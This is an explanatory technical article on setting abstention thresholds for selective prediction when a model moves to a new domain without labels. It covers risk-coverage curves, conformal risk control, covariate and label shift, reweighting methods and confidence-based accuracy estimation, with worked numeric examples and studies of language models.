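# Setting an abstention threshold on a new domain by estimating accuracy without labels

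## What is an abstention threshold, and what does a new domain change?

Selective prediction is a branch of machine learning in which models may decline to answer. A program that reads medical scans can pass a doubtful one to a radiologist, and a question-answering system can reply "I don't know". The idea goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 worked out when a recognition system should reject an input. Rabanser's *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that Chow's rule assigns a penalty of one to a wrong answer, a smaller fixed penalty to an abstention, and no penalty to a right answer. If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to answer whenever the chance of being right is at least 90%.

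Few users can say how bad an abstention is compared with an error. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) gave the example of a self-driving car, where the user would have to weigh disengaging the autopilot against a driving mistake. They instead asked the user for an error limit, the highest error rate the user will tolerate among the answers the model gives, and looked for the rule that answers as many inputs as possible within that limit. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this the bounded-improvement model, which is the version of the problem considered here.

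The machinery is simple. Each answer comes with a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. In image classification the usual score is the probability that the network assigns to its top category. For a language model it might be the degree to which repeated attempts at the same question agree. The abstention threshold, or cutoff, is a level on that scale: the model answers when the score is at or above the cutoff and abstains otherwise. Two quantities describe what happens at a cutoff t:

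coverage(t) = (inputs with score ≥ t) ÷ (all inputs)

accepted error(t) = (wrong answers with score ≥ t) ÷ (all answers with score ≥ t)

Researchers usually call accepted error "selective risk". Suppose a model has answered ten quiz questions and someone has marked the answers. Each row below shows one answer and the result of setting the cutoff at its score.

| Score | Marked | Answers given | Coverage | Wrong among them | Accepted error |
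|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.91 | right | 3 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.88 | wrong | 4 | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 0.84 | right | 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 0.79 | right | 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.73 | right | 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.58 | right | 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, the standard picture of how well a model abstains. Lowering the cutoff moves right along the curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses the curve to compare abstention methods fairly, by their error at the same coverage. That error depends heavily on the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv had the same kind of network answer 60% of the images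 under two different scores. About 10% of the accepted answers were wrong when they ranked images by top-category probability, compared with more than 20% when they ranked them by how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off.

The curve usually rises as coverage grows, but not always smoothly. In the table, accepted error jumps to 25% at the first mistake, falls to 14% as more correct answers are accepted, then jumps again. This unevenness matters when choosing a cutoff.

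Accepted error, the share of given answers that are wrong, is easy to confuse with the overall chance of releasing a wrong answer. At a cutoff of 0.73, the model answers seven of every ten questions and gets one of those seven wrong, so its accepted error is one in seven, while its overall chance of releasing a wrong answer is 10%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) draws the same distinction because some statistical guarantees for abstaining models cover only the overall chance. That chance can be tiny for a model that hardly ever answers, even if most of the answers it gives are wrong.

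### Setting a cutoff when labels exist

With marked answers for held-out data (examples the model did not train on), the basic procedure is to scan the possible cutoffs and take the lowest one whose accepted error stays within the error limit, because it has the highest coverage of those that pass. For an error limit of 15%, the cutoff in the table is 0.73.

That cutoff isn't reliable, though, because one mistake in seven answers is weak evidence that the true error rate is below 15%. The procedure replaces the observed rate with an upper limit that allows for chance variation in the sample. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) uses the binomial version. Given k wrong answers out of n, the upper limit is the largest true error rate at which a sample of n would still show k or fewer mistakes with probability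 at least δ. Here δ is the chance of failure the user will accept, often 10%. At that value, the upper limit is about 45% for one mistake in seven and 54% for no mistakes in three. No cutoff in the table comes close to passing at 15%. Ten questions are too few, since even with no mistakes it takes 15 answers to meet a 15% target and 45 to meet a 5% target.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies this to question answering with language models. It also gives a bound you can work out by hand, by adding √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) to the observed error rate. This bound is looser, at 55% for one mistake in seven. When no cutoff passes, the procedure returns none and reports that the model cannot meet the limit.

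Often no cutoff passes when samples are small and error limits are strict. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of abstention in decision systems built on language models, used 60 to 350 answered examples and an error limit of 5%. A cutoff could pass only if its observed error was below roughly 2 to 3%. In four of six runs with a Qwen model from Alibaba, no candidate cutoff passed.

Testing many cutoffs also raises the risk of choosing a bad one. If each of a thousand cutoffs has a 10% chance of passing when it should fail, some bad ones may well pass, and the lowest passing cutoff could easily be one of them. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each cutoff as a separate hypothesis and describes two main remedies. One is to fix a list of K cutoffs in advance and test each at the stricter level δ/K, as Dong and Shinnou do. The other is to start from the strictest cutoff,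 work downward, and stop at the first failure, which doesn't require dividing δ.

The two remedies can give different cutoffs. If we ignore the sampling margin, stopping at the first failure in the table would leave the cutoff at 0.91, with 30% coverage, because 0.88 fails. Scanning the whole list would lower it to 0.73, with 70% coverage. A search that starts with the strictest cutoffs can also fail early, because those cutoffs have the fewest accepted answers and so the widest margins. In one of the *SHIFT-JEV* runs, the first candidate failed and ended the search, although later ones would have passed. Angelopoulos and colleagues reduce this problem in their image-classification example by dropping every cutoff with fewer than 25 accepted answers.

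Skipping the correction is risky even under ideal conditions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a published rule that scans every cutoff, applies one small fixed allowance to the observed counts, and keeps the most permissive cutoff that passes. The paper gives an exact counterexample in which the rule's accepted error on new data exceeds the limit. The rule fails because of the unevenness visible in the table, since a run of right answers can pull the observed total back under the limit just after a run of wrong ones has pushed it over.

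The procedure works well when done properly with enough labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested it on a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. They set the cutoff using about 5,000 labeled images, aiming for an error rate of at most 1% on the images the network answered, with a 0.1% chance of exceeding that limit. On roughly 5,000 other images, the network answered 78.6% of the time and was wrong on 0.92% of those answers. Raising the error limit to 5% let it answer 96% of the time.

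All of these guarantees assume that the labeled examples and the inputs the model will later face come from the same distribution, as if a single pool had been split at random. Dong and Shinnou state this assumption explicitly.

### What a new domain changes

A change of domain breaks that assumption. The source domain is the data with labels, or known right answers. The target domain is the new data, where we have only inputs and the model's outputs. A cutoff that meets the error limit on the source may be too low for the target, letting too many wrong answers through, or too high, making the model abstain unnecessarily. Rabanser notes that either can happen when a shift makes the model's confidence unreliable.

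Part of the problem is calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Setting a cutoff on labeled data only requires that the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, because scanning the possible cutoffs will locate the right one wherever it falls on the scale. Reusing that cutoff on a new domain assumes that a given score corresponds to the same accuracy in both domains.

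Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how badly that can fail. They trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on five other question sets, drawn from sources such as news articles and trivia. Among answers with a score of 0.6, about 80% were right on SQuAD and about 45% on the other sets, so the score was too low for SQuAD and too high for the rest. Higher-scored answers may still be more likely to be right on a new domain. When all the test questions came from one kind of source, the raw scores ranked answers about as well as a second model trained to spot errors, but they did clearly worse when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed. A usable cutoff for the new domain therefore often exists at a different score from the old one, but it is hard to find without labels.

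The way a score's meaning changes depends on the kind of shift. Researchers commonly distinguish three kinds, though a real change of domain tends to mix them.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For example, an assistant tested mostly on history questions might now receive mostly medical ones, though the right answer to each question hasn't changed. Suppose that above the chosen cutoff it gets 4% of its history answers and 20% of its medical answers wrong. If history questions make up 90% of what it answers, accepted error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. If medical questions make up 90%, accepted error is 18.4%, with the same model and cutoff. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a medical system tuned on scans that are half from infants and half from adults, then deployed where 95% of patients are adults. They also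 show that giving more weight to labeled examples that resemble the new inputs can correct for the change, provided one knows how much more common each kind of input has become.

Under label shift, the mix of right answers changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Suppose a shop's assistant answers the question "Can I get a refund?" with yes or no. After the shop sells a faulty batch of kettles, "yes" is the right answer far more often, but customers who are owed a refund write the same sort of message as before, and so do customers who are not. If the assistant is worse at recognizing valid claims than invalid ones, its accepted error goes up.

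Concept shift means that the right answer to the same input changes. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may change after an election, but a model with no newer information still gives the old answer with the same score as before.

### The problem without labels

The task is to use labeled data from the source domain and unlabeled data from the target domain to find the lowest cutoff at which accepted error on the target domain stays within a given limit. The scores are enough to compute coverage on the target domain at every cutoff, but computing accepted error also requires knowing which answers are wrong.

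Several methods try to fill that gap by predicting accuracy on the target domain from labeled source data and unlabeled target data. These label-free estimators work from the model's confidence scores, from disagreement between models, or from how agreement between models tracks their accuracy across domains. Most of them predict accuracy over all inputs, which is a different quantity from accepted error. The link between the two is

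overall error = coverage × accepted error + (1 − coverage) × error among withheld answers

and the last term is as unknown as the accepted error itself. Go back to the ten quiz questions and suppose they came from a target domain, with no marks, and that an estimator correctly reported 70% accuracy. At a cutoff of 0.73 the model answers seven of them. If the three wrong answers are the three with the lowest scores, the model withholds all of them and accepted error is 0%. If all three sit among the seven, accepted error is 43%. The scores, the coverage and the overall accuracy are identical in the two cases.

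## How far does a cutoff carried over from another domain miss?

In 2020, Kamath and colleagues knew of no earlier study of abstention under domain shift in language processing. They assumed that users would mix familiar and unfamiliar questions, so each of their test sets held 4,000 questions from SQuAD, the model's training domain, and 4,000 from one of five other question sets. When the probability of the model's top answer served as the confidence score, the model could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. A perfect score, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one, would have let it answer 75% at the same accuracy.

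A second model trained to spot errors, called a "calibrator", closed some of that gap. Its seven inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a third question set, different from the one in the test. A developer is in the same position if they have labels for some outside domain but not for the one users will bring. Across all 20 pairings of outside sets, average coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56%. Most of the gain didn't depend on the outside data, since a calibrator trained only on SQuAD questions reached 54%. At 90% accuracy every method did badly. Coverage was 21% with the raw probabilities and 29% with the full calibrator, while a perfect confidence score would have allowed 67%.

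These numbers measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones in a mixed domain. They don't measure how well a cutoff carried over from SQuAD works there, because Kamath and colleagues read each coverage figure off the test mixture's own risk-coverage curve, which requires labels for the test questions. Several 2026 studies did carry cutoffs across domains, and some of the cutoffs were too strict while others were too lenient.

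### Too many wrong answers

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied tasks whose output has to fit a fixed form, such as a list of the people and places that a text mentions. Conformal risk control is the labeled-data procedure in the previous section, and Kotte used the version that stops at the first failure. The error limit was 10%, with a 10% chance of failure. Kotte then applied the source cutoff, unchanged, to a different dataset for the same task. Two transfers went from CoNLL newswire stories to social media posts (WNUT) and Wikipedia text (Few-NERD). The third went from the trivia questions of TriviaQA to Natural Questions, which are queries that people typed into Google. Six openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters gave 16 usable runs.

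| Transfer | Runs | Runs over the 10% limit | Accepted error in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL to WNUT | 6 | 5 | 19% to 67% |
| CoNLL to Few-NERD | 6 | 5 | 27% to 100% |
| TriviaQA to Natural Questions | 4 | 4 | 39% to 56% |

In the median failing run, accepted error was about 49%, nearly five times the limit. For the first two transfers, error is one minus F1, which penalizes both missed and invented names, so an output can be partly wrong. The two runs that stayed within the limit did so by answering almost nothing.

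The new domain explains only some of this. Qwen models got between 24% and 42% of the CoNLL task wrong to begin with, and Kotte found that hardly any cutoff passed at 10% on entity recognition or question answering, even when the test data came from the same dataset. Most of the carried cutoffs probably had no guarantee even on their original domain.

*SHIFT-JEV* offers a cleaner test, because its cutoffs had passed on labeled data. Its models choose from a list of options, such as which department should receive a customer's message. The researchers set each cutoff using four familiar tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, and two extra datasets that stood in for unseen domains. They then tested it under nine changed conditions, including new domains, label shift and small edits to the list of options. With three training runs per model, that made 27 tests.

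With the top option's probability as the score and an error limit of 10%, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters exceeded the limit in 15 of the 27 tests, and a 4-billion-parameter version exceeded it in 5. The researchers suggest that a single cutoff on the top probability doesn't carry across tasks with very different numbers of options. With two options, the top probability is always at least 0.5, so a score of 0.5 means the model favors neither. With 77 options, the same score means the model strongly prefers one option over most of the others.

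A learned score did better, going over the limit in 5 tests with the smaller model and 3 with the larger. It used the top probability, the gap between the top two, and the number of options. The researchers fitted it on the familiar tasks and the stand-in domains together, much as Kamath and colleagues had mixed in an outside question set. Coverage fell from 43% to 38% with the smaller model and hardly changed with the larger. These counts are only a rough description because the three training runs share the same test questions, so the 27 trials are not independent.

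The totals also don't show how differently a single cutoff can behave. The table below gives results for the larger model with the learned score in six of the nine conditions. The accuracy figures are averages over three training runs, and the other two columns come from simulated input streams using one of those runs.

| New condition | Accuracy if it answers everything | Coverage | Accepted error |
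|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 71% | 67% | 16.0% |
| News topics, with some topics far more common than others | 87% | 94% | 8.6% |
| Familiar tasks with reworded options | 90% | 91% | 7.2% |
| Customer requests, half of which fit no listed category (CLINC150) | 86% | 0% | none given |
| Financial news on Twitter, 20 topics | 60% | 0% | none given |
| Bank customers' messages, 77 categories (Banking77) | 56% | 0% | none given |

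The cutoff held under label shift and rewording, the favorable cases here. It let through too many errors on the exam questions, where the model is often wrong with high confidence. On the last three, it made the model withhold every answer.

A cutoff can also fail when the questions stay the same and only the prompt changes. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a cutoff for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC Challenge, a collection of school science questions, and then varied the prompt. With formal academic phrasing, the error rate among accepted answers stayed within the limit, at 7.8%. A prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps raised it from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the limit. Coverage also fell from 87% to 67%, so anyone watching only coverage would have thought the system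 had become more careful. Using labels for the new prompt, the researchers found a cutoff that lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

Milder changes mostly raise the average error close to the limit. In another test, Salem and colleagues set the cutoff on equal parts easy, medium and hard questions, then made half of the test questions hard. The Qwen model's average accepted error was 9.9%, just inside the limit, up from 7.0% when the two sets matched. But the error exceeded the limit in 47% of 500 random splits of the data, up from 11%. They had measured difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could produce such a failure by construction, so they repeated the test using a different model's confidence. The error still exceeded the limit in 31% of splits.

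### Needless abstention

A carried-over cutoff can also make a system abstain too often, which is harder to notice because abstentions don't produce wrong answers. Salem and colleagues also carried cutoffs from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with ten choices each, to ARC Challenge, whose questions have four. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 29% of the ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro cutoff, compared with 70% with a cutoff set on ARC itself. The Qwen model and Google's similar-sized Gemma answered none with their carried-over cutoffs.

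The Qwen result is especially wasteful because the model gets 87% of the ARC questions right when it answers all of them, and with labels from ARC it can answer 85% of them within the limit. On MMLU-Pro, however, it gets more than 56% of the questions wrong and no cutoff passes, so there was none to carry over.

Salem and colleagues tried two remedies. One gave more weight to the source examples that most resembled the new inputs, which takes no labels from the target domain. It raised Llama's coverage from 29% to 38%. The other threw out the source data and set the cutoff on a few labeled ARC questions:

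| Labeled ARC questions | Llama's coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

Twenty-five labels are too few for any cutoff to pass. At the 5% chance of failure that Salem and colleagues allowed, meeting a 10% error limit takes at least 29 answers, all of them right. But 50 labeled ARC questions gave about as much coverage as all of MMLU-Pro, and 100 gave far more than the weighted version.

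Whether a carried-over cutoff is too strict or too loose depends largely on whether the new domain is easier or harder than the old one. When Salem and colleagues set a cutoff on hard questions and applied it to easy ones, the models answered none of them, although the right cutoff would have let them answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. The researchers caution that this result is close to automatic, because this version of the test used the model's own confidence to judge difficulty. When a cutoff from easy questions was applied to hard ones, the Qwen model got 23.3% of the questions it answered wrong, in a version of the test that used a different model to judge difficulty.

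The harm from a needless abstention depends on what happens to the withheld material. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) studied long answers made up of many separate claims, each with a confidence score. When a claim scores below the cutoff, the model can replace it with a vaguer one that it is more sure of, such as a year of birth in place of an exact date. They also give a procedure for choosing a cutoff that meets a user's error limit. In a system like this, a cutoff that is too strict would remove some detail but would often still leave the reader with an answer.

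### When no cutoff works

Sometimes there is no good cutoff to find, because the model is wrong too often on the new domain. Kotte gives a formula for the least a model must withhold, which follows from the equation for overall error at the end of the previous section. At best, every withheld answer is wrong, so that none of the abstentions are wasted. Putting 100% for the error among withheld answers, and the error limit for accepted error, gives

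share withheld ≥ (overall error − error limit) ÷ (1 − error limit)

For the ten quiz questions, with three wrong and a limit of 10%, the minimum share of answers to withhold is 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. On Natural Questions, Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters got 75% to 84% of the questions wrong, so under the same limit they would have to withhold at least 72% to 82% of their answers, however the cutoff is set.

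The minimum assumes a confidence score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and real scores often fall far short of that. In *SHIFT-JEV*, the smallest Qwen model sorted 19% of the bank customers' messages correctly. By the formula, it could answer up to about 21% of them within a 10% error limit. But among its most confident 5% of decisions, 30% to 60% were wrong, on both the bank messages and the financial tweets.

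Labels from the new domain don't necessarily help. The researchers raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 68% by training it further on labeled bank messages, then used 160 more to look for a new cutoff. No cutoff passed, so the model still withheld every answer. On the financial tweets a cutoff did pass, but the model then answered only 7% of them and got 27% of those wrong, which shows that 160 labels can guarantee little.

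In the most extreme case, Salem and colleagues' transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the models released no answers under any strategy, even the one that ignored the source data and used up to 500 labeled TriviaQA questions. The researchers conclude that thresholds can't move between datasets of open-ended questions because the scores and error rates differ too much. But that doesn't explain why the cutoff also failed when it was set on TriviaQA alone. A simpler explanation is that these models, with these scores, are too weak on TriviaQA to meet a 10% error limit. Kotte's results are consistent with this. Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters got between 27% and 55% of the TriviaQA questions wrong, and cutoffs for question answering almost never met a 10% limit, even with labels from the same dataset.

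A usable cutoff is more likely to exist with a stronger model or a looser error limit. Kotte's largest model got 24% of the CoNLL task wrong. It had a cutoff that passed at a limit of 25%, and it could answer everything at a limit of 30%. The models in all these studies are small by current standards, so the share of domains with no usable cutoff is probably lower for the best systems.

Kotte advises comparing the model's overall error on the target domain with the error limit before setting a cutoff there. If the error is far above the limit, the formula shows how much the model would have to withhold. The check needs only the model's accuracy over all inputs in the new domain, but measuring that directly takes labels.

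## Can accuracy on a new domain be known without labels?

Source labels and unlabeled target inputs are enough to determine accuracy on the target domain only if we also assume something about how the two domains differ. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classification, where every right answer comes from a fixed list of labels. To set sampling error aside, the proof assumes we know exactly how often each input occurs with each label in the source domain and how often each input occurs in the target domain. The only unknown is how likely each label is for a given input in the target domain.

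They show that we can work out the accuracy of any classifier on the target domain if and only if this knowledge and our assumptions about the shift leave just one possible set of target label probabilities.

If only one set is possible, we know the chance of an error on each input, and averaging over the target inputs gives the total error. This proves one half of the result. For the other half, suppose that two sets remain possible. For example, 70% of emails with attachments might be spam under the first set and 40% under the second. A classifier that calls all those emails "not spam" is then wrong on 70% of them in one case and 40% in the other. Garg and colleagues build such a classifier for every input on which the two sets disagree, always choosing the label that is less likely under the first set than under the second. Its error is higher under the first set on each of those inputs,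 so its total error is higher too. The available data are the same in both cases, so any estimator must give the same number for both, and that number is wrong for at least one.

The proof uses a specially chosen classifier, so it doesn't show that accuracy is unknowable for every model. A given model may have the same accuracy on both possible targets. But the proof does show that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without assuming something about the classifier. Garg and colleagues accept that this applies to their own method, average thresholded confidence, which predicts accuracy from the share of target inputs whose confidence score exceeds a fitted threshold.

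*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) points out that even when a target domain's inputs look exactly like the source inputs, the labels could have changed in any way. The natural estimate in that case, that performance hasn't changed, could therefore be wrong.

### Two targets that look the same

The problem also arises with two common and reasonable assumptions. Suppose that every input is of type A or type B and that the right label is 0 or 1. The model answers 0 on A and 1 on B. In the source domain the two labels are equally common, 90% of the inputs with label 0 are of type A, and 20% of the inputs with label 1 are of type A. Out of 100 source inputs:

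| Input | Model's answer | Right label is 0 | Right label is 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 45 | 10 | 18.2% |
| B | 1 | 5 | 40 | 11.1% |

The model gets 15 of the 100 wrong. We have no labels in the target domain, but we see that 76% of the inputs are type A, up from 55%.

Label shift could explain this. If 80% of the target inputs have label 0, and each label produces A and B at the same rates as before, the share of A is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%. Covariate shift could explain it equally well. Type A has simply become more common, and each type carries each label as often as before. The two explanations imply different errors:

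| | Source | Target under label shift | Target under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total error | 15.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Error on A | 18.2% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Error on B | 11.1% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

Suppose the error limit is 15% and the model is more confident on B, where it did better in the source domain. A low cutoff lets it answer everything, and a higher one lets it answer only B. Under covariate shift, only the higher cutoff meets the limit. Under label shift, the low cutoff meets it, but the higher one gives an error of more than 30% on the accepted inputs. Only a cutoff that withholds every answer is safe in both cases.

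Total error is a poor guide here because it is lower under label shift, where the stricter cutoff fails. Someone who correctly learned that total error had fallen to 12% might raise the cutoff as an extra precaution, which would increase the error rate on accepted predictions from 12% to 33.3%.

The two assumptions can give the same total error but different accepted error. If only 10% of the inputs with label 1 in the example were of type A, the model's source error would be 10% on both types. If 80% of target inputs then had label 0, 74% of the inputs would be of type A, and total error would be 10% under either assumption. But error on B would be 10% under covariate shift and about 31% under label shift.

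### Reweighting the source labels

Each assumption comes with a way to recover the target error from the labeled source data. Under covariate shift the method is importance weighting. Each source example gets a weight equal to the share of its input in the target domain divided by its share in the source domain:

target error = average over source examples of (weight × 1 if the answer is wrong, × 0 if it is right)

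In the original example, type A went from 55% to 76% of inputs, so its weight is 76 ÷ 55 = 1.38. Type B's weight is 24 ÷ 45 = 0.53. The ten wrong answers on A now count as 13.8 and the five on B as 2.7, which gives the total error of 16.5%. With these weights, the accepted error at any cutoff is the weight of the wrong answers above the cutoff divided by the weight of all answers above it. Every B input has the same weight, so the error on B stays at 11.1%.

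Real inputs are harder to weight because a photograph or a paragraph rarely occurs twice. Garg and colleagues note that weighting by a summary of the input is enough if the summary keeps everything that bears on the label. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a similar shortcut, which computes weights for slices of the data that matter to the model's errors. Large weights also make the estimate noisy. If one kind of question makes up 1% of a thousand source examples but half of the target, ten labeled answers determine half of the estimate.

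Under label shift, the weight belongs to the label: its share in the target domain divided by its share in the source domain. We can't count the target labels, but Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to infer the weights from the model's answers. If each label still produces the same kinds of inputs, the model still answers 0 on 90% of the inputs with label 0 and on 20% of those with label 1. The shares of each answer in the target domain then give one equation per answer, where w₀ and w₁ are the weights of the two labels:

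0.45 w₀ + 0.10 w₁ = 0.76

0.05 w₀ + 0.40 w₁ = 0.24

The solution is w₀ = 1.6 and w₁ = 0.4, so label 0 rises from 50% to 80% of inputs. The five wrong answers on B, whose right label is 0, now count as 8, and the ten wrong answers on A count as 4, for a total error of 12%. The B inputs now have 8 wrong answers and 40 × 0.4 = 16 right ones, so their error is 8/24, or 33.3%, as in the table.

This works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, but every label in the target domain must also occur in the source, and the model must respond differently to different labels. If it answered 0 equally often for both labels, the equations would have many solutions. A weak model comes close to that, so small errors can change the estimate a lot. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of A moves the estimated share of label 0 by about 1.4 points. If 60% of the inputs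 with label 0 and 50% of those with label 1 were of type A, the same error would move it by 10 points.

Using either method under the wrong assumption gives a precise but false answer. Importance weighting assumes that the label probabilities for each input stay fixed, but label shift changes them. As label 0 becomes more common, the share of B inputs with label 0 rises from 11% to 33%. Lipton and colleagues describe a model that predicts pneumonia from a cough. During an epidemic, a cough is much stronger evidence of pneumonia than usual, and importance weighting would not account for that change.

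Class reweighting makes the reverse mistake by treating the extra A inputs as a sign that label 0 has become much more common. Under covariate shift, the true share of label 0 is about 65% rather than 80%. Of every 100 target inputs, 13.8 are A inputs that the model gets wrong, but class reweighting estimates only 4.

### Choosing an assumption

Knowing how the data arise can help in choosing between label shift and covariate shift. Lipton and colleagues, citing earlier work by Schölkopf and others, connect label shift with predicting causes from effects. For example, a disease causes its symptoms, so it can become more common without its symptoms changing. Covariate shift fits predicting effects from causes, such as a harvest from rainfall. If some unobserved factor affects both the input and the label, neither assumption holds, though Lipton and colleagues think label shift may still be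 a good approximation.

Unlabeled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In the example, no mix of labels can make type A less than 20% or more than 90% of inputs, so a target with 95% A would show that something else had changed. Lipton and colleagues describe a general version of this test, which reweights the source inputs by the estimated label weights and checks whether they then resemble the target inputs. Passing the test is only weak evidence of label shift, because the 76% target passes whichever explanation is true. Covariate shift allows any mix of inputs, so unlabeled data can't rule it out as long as the source domain covers every input in the target.

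Missing labels in the source data can also make the label probabilities appear to have changed when they haven't. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes this problem for data in which only some inputs have labels and the chance of having one depends on the input. For example, a clinic might confirm a diagnosis only for the patients it sends for a scan.

Chen and colleagues propose a broader assumption that covers label shift and many covariate shifts. The labels and a few input features can change together, as long as the distribution of the other features, given the labels and those few features, stays the same. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Over two years, the rate of leaving rises in some states and falls in others, but the customers who leave in a given state look much as they did before. The method can then estimate the new mix of states and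 labels from the other features, if those features differ enough between combinations of state and label. The method breaks down when too many features change, and its guarantee can fail once more than half of them do. It can't help in the A/B example, where the input has only one feature. On real datasets with natural shifts, it cut the error in estimating performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches, but users still have to accept the assumption.

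Recent methods still have this requirement. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a new estimator for models that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data, and it is designed for covariate shift.

### When the right assumption is still not enough

Under covariate shift, source labels determine the label of a target input only if that input also occurs in the source domain. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how little the assumption helps without this overlap. Suppose a row of numbered points is divided so that the source domain has only the odd points, all labeled 0, and the target has only the even ones. Covariate shift holds whatever the labels of the even points are, because no point occurs in both domains. The two domains are also almost indistinguishable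 by any rule that splits the row at one point. Yet the even points could all be labeled 0 or all be labeled 1, so a model that always answers 0 could be 100% or 0% accurate on the target.

Their theorems concern learning a good classifier, which is harder than judging an existing one, but the argument is the same. Any classifier the learner produces has error rates that add up to 100% across the two cases, so it does no better than a coin flip in at least one of them. Ben-David and colleagues also proved that assuming covariate shift isn't enough to learn a good classifier, even when a single simple rule would do well in both domains.

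They used a related example to show that reweighting can backfire. The source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and all are labeled 1 except those between 85 and 95, which are labeled 0. The learner has to pick one point and answer 1 below it and 0 above it. The best choice for the source is 85, which is wrong only on the 5% of inputs above 95. The target inputs are all above 95. If their labels are 1, the rule learned from the source gets all of them wrong, and reweighting the source examples toward the target gets all of them right. If their labels are 0, the results are reversed, and the learner can't tell which case it is in because it has the same data in both.

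Strict overlap is rare with text or images, so in practice people assume that similar inputs have similar labels. Even under strong assumptions of this sort, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, as Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*. Most of those examples can be unlabeled.

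The option to abstain makes the problem easier. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, assume that one fixed rule from a known family labels every input in both domains, without noise. Their algorithm considers all the rules in the family that fit the source labels, and chooses where to abstain so that the worst of them would cost as little as possible. With Chow's penalties, where α is the penalty for abstaining, the average cost on the target domain is at most

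α × (distance between the domains) + 2d log₂(3n) ÷ n

where the distance runs from 0 for identical mixes of inputs to 1 for no overlap, d measures the complexity of the family, and n is the number of labeled source examples and also of unlabeled target ones. If the distance is 0.1 and an abstention costs a tenth of an error, the first term is 1%. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the second adds about 0.4%. Accepted error can't then exceed 1.4% on average, because each abstention costs 10%, and a higher error rate among the answers would push the average cost over the bound.

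It is therefore possible to cap accepted error without target labels or an estimate of total accuracy. This requires assuming that a fixed, noise-free rule determines the labels, which is false in the A/B example because the same input can have either label. The family of rules must also be simple relative to the amount of data. For large neural networks, d can be so big that the bound exceeds 100%.

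## How do confidence scores predict accuracy?

A model that can abstain already attaches a confidence score to every answer, so collecting scores on the target domain takes no extra work. The main estimators make different assumptions about how those scores relate to errors.

### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the mean confidence score on the target domain. If the model is calibrated there, the mean score equals the accuracy. The estimate can also be correct without calibration, since overconfidence on some answers can offset underconfidence on others.

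The ten marked quiz questions from the start can serve as source data. The model got seven right, and its scores averaged 77.3%. If its scores on ten unmarked questions from a target domain are 0.97, 0.93, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.65, 0.61, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.41, they average 70%, so average confidence predicts seven correct answers. But the same method would have predicted 77.3% accuracy on the source data, where the true accuracy was 70%. A model that is overconfident on familiar questions is probably overconfident on unfamiliar ones too.

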